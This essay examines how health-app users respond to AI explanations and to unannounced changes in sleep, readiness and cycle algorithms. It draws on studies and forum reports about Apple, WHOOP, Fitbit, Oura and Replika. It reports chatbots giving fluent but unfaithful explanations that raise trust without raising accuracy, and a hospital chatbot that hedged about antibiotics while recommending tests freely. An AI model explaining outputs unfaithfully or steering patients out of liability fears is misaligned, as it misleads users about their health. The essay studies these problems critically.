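When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly. The helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they did not see the correct answers, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Several bad arguments in a row did not make them more wary. Conversation was substantially more persuasive than a plain statement of the model's answer.

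The questions were not about health, but the finding is relevant to health apps, which differ greatly in how much feedback their users get. The user of a period tracker finds out every month whether the prediction was right. Someone whose symptom checker suggests migraine usually doesn't find out, because a headache that fades by evening is consistent with many other diagnoses. This evidence suggests that explanations are a poor substitute for learning the outcome, yet users depend on explanations most when an app gives them little feedback.

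*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions with AI checked facts less and performed worse.

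Caution can make a chatbot seem less credible. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared transcripts of two chatbots, one that prescribed medicine and one that declined to. Several found the first more credible because they expected a prescription from a visit to the doctor and saw little value in a consultation without one.

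Some errors start with the user. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study of language models as medical assistants for the public (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). In 30 conversations they inspected, people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave misleading information back. A list of the symptoms behind an answer could help a user catch a mistyped entry, but it won't help her if she left out a stiff neck because she didn't know that it matters with a headache.

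Some kinds of explanation may help more than others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. That figure covers only appropriate changes, and the physicians' experience with citations is a reason to count inappropriate ones too. The paper also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped when they showed where and why the AI might fail.

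### When a chatbot explains another model's result

All this concerns how people react to an explanation. Whether the explanation matches the actual calculation is a separate question, which becomes pressing when one model calculates a result and a chatbot explains it.

Suppose a recovery score starts at 80 and loses three points for every millisecond that heart rate variability is below the user's average, and two points for every hour of sleep short of eight. After a night with variability 7 milliseconds below average and six hours of sleep, the score is 80 − 21 − 4 = 55. The user asks the app's chatbot why her score is so low, and it replies that she slept only six hours. This is true, and short sleep is a plausible reason to feel unrecovered. But eight hours of sleep would have raised her score only to 59, while normal variability would have raised it to 76. She may go to bed early and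 not consider that she might be getting ill.

To test such an explanation, someone has to change the input it names, rerun the calculation and check whether the score moves as the explanation implies. The company can do this, but users generally can't, because they can't repeat last night with two more hours of sleep.

In the skin experiment, too, a separate image model classified each mole, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the result. The dermatologists who rated those reasons checked whether they fitted the photograph and would help with a diagnosis, but not whether the image model had used the features that GPT-4V named. The image model might have responded to the border of the mole or to something irrelevant in the picture, and GPT-4V could have written the same explanation either way.

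An explanation written to fit a prediction will support it even when the prediction is wrong. If a chatbot can argue equally well that a mole is melanoma and that it is harmless, neither argument is a reason to believe its conclusion. This would explain why lay people became more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

Unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a "bogus explanation" (one that is plausible but unfaithful) than when it gave none, and people tended to go with their own intuition. This result may not apply to health apps, because most people have opinions about songs but few have any about the borders of moles.

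Faithfulness alone isn't enough either. The rules in the insulin experiment were faithful, because the invented system followed them, and people's decisions still didn't clearly improve. A faithful explanation gives users a chance to find an error, but they need to know enough to recognise it.

These experiments give reason to be suspicious of a chatbot's fluent explanation of a recovery score. But none measured how often a chatbot's reasons match another model's calculation, and none tested the coaching chatbots in wearable apps.

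### Do explanations at least prepare people for the doctor?

Someone could accept these findings and still defend explanations, arguing that catching the app's errors is the doctor's job and that explanations teach users about their condition and help them ask better questions. Xu makes a version of this argument in the interview with Columbia University. He thinks a good system would send patients to the clinic with what they noticed, what they learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. He wants to avoid patients arriving convinced of a wrong diagnosis, because the doctor then has to find the right one and also talk them out of the wrong one.

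The evidence on learning is modest. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those given AI predictions were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% in the control group. They were also more confident, although they were still wrong more than three-quarters of the time. They had no better understanding of what to do next, which is what a patient most needs to know. The trial tested an AI tool as a whole, so a version designed to teach might do better.

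*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the claim about doctors. This field experiment in a Chinese hospital covered more than 10,000 visits and randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. Of the physicians who saw some of these patients, 24.8% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of other physicians. Physicians who saw chatbot patients also rated their patients' understanding slightly higher. This supports the reply, though the estimates are imprecise with only 171 physicians.

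Patients with access were less likely to be very satisfied with the visit, and 84.5% of them intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without access. Both groups bought prescribed medicines and completed tests about equally often, so the difference in intentions did not clearly affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues consider lower compliance ambiguous, since it could reflect informed scepticism or disregard of good advice.

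The chatbot also influenced the consultation. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to developers' fear of liability. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. Only 17% of them used it, so the effect on users was probably several times larger. Physicians considered the patients better prepared, but that preparation partly reflected the chatbot's tendency to warn about medicines and recommend tests.

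Chen's team compared having a chatbot with not having one, so they can't say how much the chatbot's explanations contributed. Their patients had also booked an appointment beforehand. If a symptom checker wrongly tells someone that she can stay at home, and its explanation convinces her, she may never see a doctor who could catch the mistake.

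## What has happened when apps changed their scores or screens?

The diarist with PCOS welcomed the change when Stardust stopped counting how many days late her period was after 30 days, but Zhou and colleagues report that the lack of an explanation left her "confused and empty". This is a single diary entry by a researcher who was studying such apps at the time. It shows that even a change the user likes can unsettle her, but not how often that happens.

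Her account also doesn't show why the count disappeared. Stardust's makers may have released a new version, or the app may always drop the count after 30 days. She couldn't tell from the screen whether the app had hidden its estimate or no longer had one.

A company can change the model, which turns sensor readings or logged dates into a prediction. It can keep the same model and change the cut-offs and labels, which turn a score into a word such as "good". Or it can change only the screen.

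When a company changes its model or cut-offs, it also has to decide what to do with past results. If it keeps them, the user's history mixes two methods and may jump on the day of the change. If it recalculates them, the history is consistent but no longer shows the scores the user remembers and may have acted on.

### The same sleep under a new label

Apple's sleep score shows what can happen when only the cut-offs for its labels change. According to Apple's user guide, the watch gives up to 50 points for how long the wearer slept, up to 30 for a consistent bedtime and up to 20 for few interruptions, then labels the total. A night with 40 points for duration, 25 for bedtime and 10 for interruptions scores 75.

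Until December 2025, the Apple Watch labelled a Sleep Score of 75 "High". On 12 December, Apple released watchOS 26.2, a software update that raised the cut-offs, and 75 became "OK". 9to5Mac's *watchOS 26.2 makes a big change to Sleep Score, here’s what’s different* lists the old and new cut-offs and reports that the score is still calculated the same way.

| Label | Before watchOS 26.2 | From watchOS 26.2 |
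|---|---|---|
| Very Low | 0–29 | 0–40 |
| Low | 30–49 | 41–60 |
| OK | 50–69 | 61–80 |
| High | 70–89 | 81–95 |
| Excellent (renamed Very High) | 90–100 | 96–100 |

Of the 101 possible scores, 39 moved down one label (30 to 40, 50 to 60, 70 to 80 and 90 to 95), and none moved up.

Imagine a woman who scores 75 every night that December. Her app labels the score "High" for a week, then "OK" the week after she installs the update. She could plausibly blame Christmas parties, stress at work or a cold coming on. She could see that her sleep had not changed if she judged both weeks by the same cut-offs, which would make them both "High" or both "OK", or if she had been watching the number instead of the word.

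New cut-offs can also hide a real decline. If another user's score fell from 84 to 75 that week, he too would see "High" and then "OK". If both users later learned about the new cut-offs, both might stop worrying, even though the second user's sleep did get worse.

Apple announced the change in half a line of its release notes. MacRumors' *Apple Releases watchOS 26.2 With Sleep Score Updates* (2025) reproduces the notes, which list "Refinements to sleep score classifications and notification controls". The version on Apple's website, *About watchOS 26 Updates*, is equally brief. Neither gives the cut-offs or indicates that they went up. Apple's user guide lists only the current cut-offs, so someone who looked up a score of 75 would learn that it was "OK" but not that it had recently been "High". A typical user could easily have missed the change, and couldn't have worked out its effect from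 the notes.

The technology press explained the change much better. 9to5Mac published both sets of cut-offs when the first test version came out, along with Apple's reasons. Apple considered "Very High" more objective than "Excellent" and hoped it would confuse people less when a score didn't match how they felt that day. Apple also drew on data from its own heart and movement study.

The new cut-offs may well be better. Under the old ones, five or six hours of restless sleep could be rated "High", according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges*. But the change still makes the weeks before and after the update hard to compare. AppleInsider rightly warned readers that a change might reflect the new ranges and not worse sleep, but it said their numbers might move, when only the labels did.

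A reader of the MacRumors article wrote that "my excellent days may not have been so excellent". It is unclear whether Apple relabelled past nights, because neither its release notes nor the 9to5Mac comparison covers nights before the update. If Apple did, a user who remembers a run of "High" nights will find them labelled "OK" and may doubt her memory. If it didn't, her history will show a drop at the update even if her sleep stayed the same.

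### New models, old records

A new model is harder to notice than a new label because it changes the numbers. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, replaced its sleep model on 24 February 2025 and kept its users' earlier results. Wareable's *Whoop rolls out sleep tracking update to improve stage accuracy* reports that the company had described the new model in a blog post a week earlier. A note in the app told users that their historical data would stay the same.

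WHOOP's help answer *Are you going to update my past data* warned that sleep trends might shift from the date of the change and that this was "not a change in how you're actually sleeping". Without the warning, users were likely to mistake the shift for a real change in their sleep. Anyone who opened the app around that time had a fair chance of seeing the note, but someone who looked at a six-month chart in July would have had to remember the date.

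The help answer didn't give the direction of the shift. Notebookcheck reports that some users on Reddit saw much less time recorded as awake. A drop is less likely than a rise to alarm users, but it can still mislead them. A user who had given up coffee a few days earlier could have thought that was why they seemed to be sleeping better.

WHOOP also told users that it had not changed the algorithm for its recovery score. But a score can move even when its formula stays the same, because a new model may change one of the inputs. WHOOP (2026) acknowledged such an effect a year later, in a running list of updates on its website. It announced on 25 February that a new algorithm had made its heart-rate tracking more accurate. Users would not see a new screen, but the data behind their recovery, strain and sleep results would be more precise. The entry does not estimate how far those results might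 move. WHOOP asks readers to check the list regularly, but few people who already own a band are likely to do so.

Apple replaced its sleep-stage model in watchOS 26.0 in 2025, about three months before it raised the cut-offs for the sleep score. The release notes presented the sleep score as a new feature but did not mention the new model. Apple documented the model in October, in an appendix to a technical paper on how the watch estimates sleep stages.

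In that appendix, Apple (2025) reports that the new model agrees more closely with human experts who score sleep from laboratory recordings. Median agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a typical night, the new model recognised 78.9% of people's waking time, up from 75.0%, but slightly less of their sleep (96.8%, down from 97.9%).

If the medians applied exactly to a night with seven hours of sleep and one hour awake, the old model would report about 54 minutes awake and the new one about 61. A little over two of the seven extra minutes would be wakefulness that the old model missed, and the rest would be sleep that the new model wrongly counted as wakefulness. Apple's other measure, which pools the time awake across all nights, shows a bigger gain in detecting wakefulness (from 70% to 79%), so a larger share of the extra minutes may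 be real wakefulness. Still, although the new model is better overall, a wearer who says she was asleep when it recorded her as awake can be right.

The shift was larger among patients whom sleep clinics were testing for possible disorders. The share of their time awake that the model correctly detected rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, while the share of their time asleep that it correctly detected fell from 97.5% to 95.0%. By the same arithmetic, if a patient slept for six hours and lay awake for two, the reported time awake would rise from 96 minutes to about 122. People who sleep badly may therefore have seen the biggest increase, and they are also the most likely to worry about it.

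In *Sleep score has changed for the worse since iOS upgrade*, a thread on Apple's support forum, one user reported about 20 more minutes awake per night, starting exactly when they installed the new software. Another called Apple Support and concluded from the call that "the watch was fine and it must be me". That user had started tracking because of insomnia and had been reassured to see seven or eight hours of sleep despite some time awake. After watchOS 26.2, the figure fell to four or five hours, and the user stopped wearing the watch at night.

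The new cut-offs can't explain that fall in hours, since they affect only the label. The new model might explain some of it, but that model came with an earlier update, and a difference of three hours is far larger than you'd expect from Apple's averages. Someone else in the thread suggested that perhaps the watch had been wrong before and was correct now. They asked, "How can you know?", and nobody in the thread could answer.

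### When the past changes too

Notebookcheck's *Fitbit users flag issues after changes made to popular feature* (September 2024) described a new version of Fitbit's readiness score, which used a new algorithm and no longer required a subscription. Existing users apparently had to wait seven days for their next score. Some reported that their data disappeared for a while and came back with different past scores. Notebookcheck presumed that the new algorithm had produced these scores, but Fitbit had not yet acknowledged the problem. People who followed the launch knew about the new algorithm, but this did little to prepare them for changes to their past scores.

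Google, which owns Fitbit, has since given a clearer warning. On 19 May 2026, it turned the Fitbit app into Google Health. In its help pages, Google tells people who already used the readiness score that it has changed the calculation and that scores for previous days may change after they update the app. While it works out the new scores, the screen may show "No score", which looks more like a fault than a notice. Users have to look for the warning, and many will do that only after something seems wrong.

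Recalculating past scores spares users a false jump in their history, but it also replaces the scores they acted on. For example, a runner might have trained hard one Monday because her readiness was 68, which Google now labels "high". After the update, that Monday shows 55, or "moderate". If she injured herself that day, her history would wrongly suggest that she had ignored a moderate score.

Google also slightly changed what the score measures by replacing recent activity with resting heart rate in the calculation. A hard workout now lowers the score only if the body shows signs of strain, and the score can be low even after several quiet days. The labels changed from "low", "good" and "excellent" to "low", "moderate" and "high", and Google warns that the labels on some devices may not match those in the phone app. The help text is undated, and some of these details may go back to the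 2024 version, so it isn't certain how much changed in 2026.

The overhaul changed more than the readiness score. In a separate list of changes, Google states that most people's apps updated automatically. Google revised the algorithms for sleep tracking and the sleep score. It also stopped using height and weight to estimate cardio fitness, so that estimate could change even if the user's fitness had not. It renamed the stress score "Resilience" and replaced the number with the words "Optimal", "Balanced" and "Low", so users cannot extend an old chart of stress scores. After 15 July 2026, Google deleted the data from features it had removed.

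Regular users could not have missed the new name and layout, but a new sleep algorithm is easier to overlook in a redesign on this scale because it is one line in a long list. The list also doesn't give the size of the improvement. Charton, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of updated Sleep Tracking algorithms*, report that new algorithms developed at Google classified 77% of sleep stages correctly, compared with 71% for the existing Fitbit algorithm. The higher average is good news for users as a group, but they can't tell from it whether their own charts will show more or less deep sleep. The adjustments also continued, and a list of fixes that Android Authority published that same month included better detection of brief moments awake.

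In one puzzling case, past heart rate variability readings from a person's Apple Watch changed between two exports. The Harvard biostatistician J. P. Onnela describes the case on the website of Beiwe, a research platform. The wearer exported the readings on 5 September 2020 and again on 15 April 2021. Both files covered the same 640 days, starting on 6 December 2018, with 18 days missing, so they should have been identical.

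The two files had similar averages, 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the variance fell from 1,240 to 572. This means a daily reading was typically about 24 milliseconds from the average in the second file, compared with about 35 in the first. The correlation between the files was 0.67, so one set of readings accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. A day that stood out as unusually low in the first file might look ordinary in the second.

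MacRumors' *Researchers Struggle to Use Apple Watch in Studies* attributed a mismatch between two files of one wearer's data to changes in Apple's algorithms. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch 'black box' algorithms unreliable for medical research* (2021) later added that Apple had told The Verge it does not apply algorithm changes to past data. Apple could not explain the mismatch but suggested that the third-party app used for the export might be responsible. Either explanation is possible, and nobody outside Apple can tell which is right from so little data.

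Whatever the cause, there was no notice, and an ordinary user would have had no reason to compare two exports. The research team that had been considering the watch went back to medical-grade devices. Onnela wants access to the raw data, or at least to be told when an algorithm changes.

### "Is it me or my Fitbit?"

The best record of how users react comes from Fitbit's sleep tracking in the summer of 2025. From June, people noticed that their trackers showed more time awake. On 1 August, Fitbit (2025) explained in its community forum, to anyone who had noticed a change, that it had updated its technology to capture brief awakenings the old system missed, so time awake might "increase slightly". According to Android Authority's *Fitbit promised better sleep tracking with new update* (2025), the post confirmed what users had been reporting for weeks. The post didn't make clear at first which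 devices were affected, but Fitbit later added a list.

The change was unannounced until 1 August, and after that the notice reached only people who read the forum. A forum is a poor place for such a notice because most people who wear a tracker have no reason to visit it. One user who had been looking for answers since June found the post on 31 August, after two months of asking in other threads.

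Users came up with their own explanations for the change. One had just bought a new Fitbit and thought replacing the old one had been a mistake. Another was convinced that Fitbit had simply moved everyone to the "sensitive" sleep setting, which counted movement as time awake. This theory had some support, since the user could still switch between the settings but found that it no longer made a difference. Fitbit described the change as new technology, and Google has since removed the setting.

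Others worried about their health. Jan871, in *Readiness score is high but my sleep score has gone down drastically*, found the new scores "very worrying" and asked, "is it me or my Fitbit". Another user, not Fitbit, told Jan871 about the algorithm change. Jan871 then planned to compare scores with their husband's Fitbit, a Charge 4, but that model was on Fitbit's list of affected devices, so both trackers would have used the new method.

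In *Fitbit recently changed Sleep Algorithm*, a thread with 65 replies, one user said their average score had dropped from the low 80s to the 60s and 70s. This user claimed that Fitbit's engineers had not told the support staff about the change, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed this. Another wrote that the low scores were "Causing me much concern over my health" and that Fitbit should give a warning next time. Later, someone whose readings had returned to normal guessed that Fitbit had adjusted the algorithm again. That may be right, but the readings could also have recovered because the person was sleeping better.

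The most serious case came from someone caring for a sister with Alzheimer's disease. The sister's tracker had begun to show her awake for a couple of hours once or twice a night, and she couldn't remember whether she had been. The carer feared that the sister was getting worse, but after finding Fitbit's post concluded that "it's her Fitbit that has changed and not her mental health".

The post did not justify the carer's relief, understandable as it was. Fitbit had described a slight increase from brief awakenings, not hours awake at a time. The carer was also confused because their own Fitbit, the same model, seemed to be working normally. Alzheimer's disease can disturb sleep, so the sister may really have been awake. Without knowing how large a shift the update could cause, the carer could mistake a software change for an illness, or the reverse.

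These posts show that such reactions occurred, but not how common they were, because people who noticed nothing or didn't mind had little reason to write. The user who answered Jan871 had seen more time awake but not much effect on the sleep score. Some complaints probably had other causes too, because in the same weeks users reported missing data and trackers that treated a trip to the bathroom as the end or the start of the night.

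### A change that came with its reasons

On 26 February 2025, Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep and recovery, announced that its readiness score would account for the menstrual cycle. After ovulation, body temperature and resting heart rate normally rise and heart rate variability falls. The old algorithm had treated these shifts as signs of strain, so many women got low scores in the second half of every cycle.

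Oura explained this in its blog post. It estimated that women whose scores had been disproportionately low would gain four to five points on average, and that days with such scores would become 81% less frequent in that part of the cycle. These are the company's own figures, and it didn't explain in the post how it calculated them or what would happen to scores from earlier cycles.

The new calculation applied only to members who had turned on a feature called Cycle Insights. Those who turned it on because of the announcement knew why their scores might rise. But a member who had turned it on months earlier, perhaps to see her fertile window, could have gained five points without reading the blog, and might have thought she was recovering better.

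Users who did read the post could check whether the update explained a change in their own scores. If a woman's readiness rose by about five points in the two weeks before her period, the update would be a likely reason. A rise of 15 points during her period would need another explanation.

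## What does an unannounced change do to trust, and does notice help?

People who use an app for long enough learn when they can depend on it. A woman may find that her period tracker is accurate except after long flights, and ignore it in those months. Her trust is calibrated to one model. If the company replaces that model, what she learned may no longer be true, even if the new model is more accurate on average.

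Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a measure of how much of this knowledge still holds after an update. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose both models are tested on the same 1,000 cases. The old one gets 800 right and the new one 860, but the new one gets only 720 of those 800 right, so its compatibility score is 90%.

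| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 720 divided by 800, or 0.90. The new model corrects 140 old mistakes but makes 80 new ones, all in cases where users had good reason to trust the app.

A user who follows every prediction gains from this update, because 860 of them are now right instead of 800. But the update harms a user who has learned exactly which 800 predictions to follow and asks a doctor about the other 200. Until she learns the new pattern, she follows 80 predictions that are now wrong and misses the 140 corrections, which are all among the 200 predictions she has learned to ignore.

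Nobody knows an app that precisely, and the measure works only where there is a right answer. There is one for a period date, but for sleep stages there is one only if a laboratory records the night. A readiness score has no right answer, so nobody can calculate how compatible a new readiness formula is with the old one.

Chatbots pose another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot has a nine in ten chance of answering any given question correctly, two runs of the same version will have a compatibility of about 0.90. Anyone comparing two versions would first have to measure how consistent the old one was.

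### A better model and a worse result

Bansal's team tested the effect of updates in an online game in which paid workers inspected boxes on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each box as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead get the correct answer with certainty, but earned nothing for it.

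Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so workers who accepted every label would break even on average. To make money, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update introduced no new mistakes, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. In another, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right.

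Workers did better after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they did worse than people who had kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

A worker who knew the old pattern perfectly would earn an average of $3.20 per 100 boxes. In the worst case, all of the new Marvin's mistakes would fall on boxes she had learned to accept. If she kept to her old rule, she would gain 4 cents on each of 65 boxes out of 100 and lose 16 cents on each of 15, leaving her with 20 cents.

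The workers' results later levelled off again. But the game probably makes recovery look easier than it would be with a health app, because the workers found out after every box whether they had chosen well. Someone with a 28-day cycle would need nearly six years to see 75 predicted periods, and many users of symptom checkers never learn the right answer. The game's heavy fine for mistakes is closer to the stakes of a misjudged fertile window than to those of a misjudged night's sleep.

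Ordinary retraining does not reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved performance every time, but compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model fails on 60% of those cases. Few companies would make such a drastic update to a mature product, so these figures are probably lower than those for a typical health app.

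Developers can reduce the problem by penalising a new model during training for mistakes the old one did not make. In Bansal's tests, some added compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users, who may depend on different parts of a model. This improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, although the gains varied widely. A compatible update would spare users some relearning even if they never heard about it.

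### Can people tell that a model has changed?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to use face recognition to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Each person ran eight searches, and the system chose at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous one.

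People correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change after 57% of the real switches and after 62% of the searches in which the model had stayed the same. The two models differed widely, with the old one returning 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. The screen showed the number for each search when people compared them.

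Participants could not tell when the model had changed, but they responded to the better results and rated the new model as more accurate. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave it 34 and the old model 18. They also found slightly more of the correct matches with the new model (63% against 56%), but were no better at avoiding wrong ones.

People who wear a sleep tracker have some advantages over these participants. Most of the participants' searches were for different faces, while a wearer sees the same chart about the same body every morning, so a lasting jump may stand out. Several Fitbit users noticed one in 2025, though they couldn't tell from the chart what had caused it.

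### Explaining a disappointing result

One experiment gave people an explanation when they received a lower grade than they had hoped for. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people on an online course who had written an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other students. Software adjusted the peer grades for harsh or careless graders. Each person saw their final grade with one of three amounts of information, then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

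| Information shown with the grade | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying that it came from peers | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How the software adjusted for bias and accuracy | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus each peer's grade and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students who saw only the basic sentence, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. The gap disappeared when students saw a description of the procedure, but returned when they also saw the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the unwelcome result.

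The finding supports giving a short reason rather than a full calculation, but the evidence is weak. The gap closed partly because trust was higher among the disappointed students and partly because it was lower among the rest. Kizilcec found that the effect of a disappointing grade varied with the amount of information (*P* = .035), but did not directly test whether the description raised trust among the disappointed students. The description also presented the procedure as a correction for unfair graders, and a more neutral description might have reassured fewer people.

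Like a low sleep score, a low grade is a number about the user that is calculated by software and open to doubt. But these students received only one grade, so they had no earlier one from a different algorithm to compare it with. The experiment tests whether giving a reason softens a surprise, but it doesn't test whether people benefit from hearing that a model has changed. It also can't show whether the students who regained trust were right to.

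### Telling people about a new model

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, came closer to testing a notice. They had 300 people judge an AI's identifications of either shapes or animals, some familiar, such as a cat, and some obscure, such as a markhor. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten rounds, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

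Before the last ten rounds, one group in each task read a message saying that the AI's model had been upgraded. Other groups read an apology, a promise to do better or a denial of responsibility, and one group read no message. Trust ended up about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale with the upgrade message than with no message, although the AI performed equally well in both groups. All the messages acknowledged that trust had fallen and expressed hope of regaining it. This shared wording alone can't explain the result, because trust also ended up higher with the upgrade message than with the promise or the denial.

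The message raised trust above its level in the first ten rounds, even though the AI had been just as accurate then. One participant trusted the AI more because they assumed the new model would be more accurate. The AI had in fact improved since the rounds just before the message. Pareek and colleagues did not test what happens when a company announces an upgrade that makes a model worse.

Their results also bear on the earlier suspicion that an accurate period date makes people trust the ovulation date beside it. Participants couldn't check the AI's answers about obscure items, so they judged them by its answers about familiar ones. The odds of accepting an answer about an obscure item were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just identified a familiar one correctly. If people treat trackers the same way, an update that makes period dates more accurate could raise trust in ovulation dates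 that are no more accurate than before.

People who are told only that a model has changed have to work out how. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available, without describing it, and let them switch between the two. Over two weeks, the users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. They also formed conflicting theories about how the models differed, and were often wrong. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one thought the new model could read words attached to the photos.

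Showing people the difference seems to work better than notice alone. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people trained a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program offered an updated agent that could be better or worse than the old one. One group only read a notice that the agent had been updated. Others watched the old and new agents side by side on the same grid as before, on a random one, or on the one where the agents' scores differed most.

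People tended to assume that their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had warned the groups who saw demonstrations that updates could do harm. Those who saw the grid with the greatest difference were significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent. A sleep app could similarly show one recent night as scored by each model. But the players could judge which agent did better because they knew what each ball was worth, while a user who sees 78 from one model and 64 from the other can't tell which is closer to the truth. She would learn only that the same night can produce both scores, though that may be enough to stop her looking for an illness.

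*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests that developers send out a written description of how the new model behaves along with the update. For a sleep tracker, developers might tell users that the model now counts brief awakenings but more often mistakes lying still for being awake. A marketing department might want to leave out the new weakness, but omitting it would encourage users to trust the new model in every case.

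### Updates to computers, feeds and companions

An unpleasant surprise can affect how people treat later updates. In *Betrayed By Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed non-expert Windows users and found that bad experiences, even ones as minor as a change to the screen, often led them to refuse future updates, including ones that mattered for security. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues compared what 37 Windows 7 users believed their computers were doing with the computers' logs, and concluded that automated updates had unintended consequences for security.

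Like the users in these studies, people who lose patience with changing health scores may refuse the update that corrects the scores. They may also stop wearing the device, as one Apple Watch user with insomnia did at night. But Windows users knew that something had been installed, whereas many health predictions depend on models on a company's servers, which the company can update without users seeing the change or being able to refuse it.

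The evidence from social media and entertainment is less relevant to health apps. Mohanty and colleagues cite research on users distressed by changes to recommendation algorithms, and a study of a 2019 Spotify update that frustrated people by removing features they had used to organise their music. Kizilcec cites a study of Facebook's news feed in which greater awareness of the algorithm could make people more engaged but not necessarily more satisfied. People can judge a feed or a playlist by looking at it or listening to it, but they can't judge an estimate of deep sleep that way, so they may complain less about a bad change to the estimate and still be harmed more by it.

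Replika, an AI companion app, is a more extreme case. In early 2023 its maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and many users protested. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment and reports that roughly half of the app's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The researchers proposed that users would feel their companion had become someone else, an effect the paper calls identity discontinuity. They also expected the loss of a companion to cause more mourning and more harm to mental health than the loss of an app, car or game character.

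Events like this are hard to interpret. The company may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, so the periods before and after the change can't be cleanly separated, and nobody assigned users at random to keep the old version. Users were also grieving a relationship, whereas a new sleep model takes away a familiar scale. The closest health equivalent would be a coaching chatbot that someone has confided in for months. A weaker parallel is the diarist who wondered, after seven years with Flo, whether the app knew her body better than she did. A user who feels that way could take a new model's different answers personally.

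### The case against notices

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the name "update opacity" to the inability to tell why a model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. An ordinary explanation doesn't help, because it covers only the current model. For example, a screen that attributes tonight's score of 64 to restlessness doesn't explain why a similar night in May scored 78.

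Hatherley is sceptical that notices would solve this. One proposal is for developers to issue "update cards" listing changes in a model's accuracy, training data and limits. A model that changes every other day would need about 180 cards a year. The cards would describe the model in general, not the case in front of the user, and would add to what people already have to read. Explanations that compare two versions directly might be more useful, but they could sound plausible while only approximating the real difference, and make people overconfident.

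Hatherley writes mainly about doctors and other experts, and offers no data on whether people read notices. The objection about volume probably applies more strongly to lay users, who have less reason to study a list of changes. But it applies only to announcing every change. A company can run the old and new models on a user's data from the past month and skip the notice if her results barely change.

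Another possible objection to Hatherley is that people change their minds too, often without saying why. Hatherley answers that patients and colleagues can question a doctor who gives new advice, and that unexplained changes also cause problems when people make them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and poorly explained changes to the guidance on protective equipment left many doctors confused and distrustful. This example is evidence against making changes silently, but it also shows that frequent announcements without clear reasons can do harm.

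Notices might also make people doubt results that haven't changed. The face-recognition experiment gives this worry some support, since people repeatedly asked whether the model had changed usually said yes when it hadn't. But these false beliefs had little effect on their behavior. When they thought the model had switched, they scrolled through about two more results but spent no more time searching and made no more comparisons. Mistaken doubts about a photograph had no consequences for them, so someone who doubts her fertility app may react more strongly.

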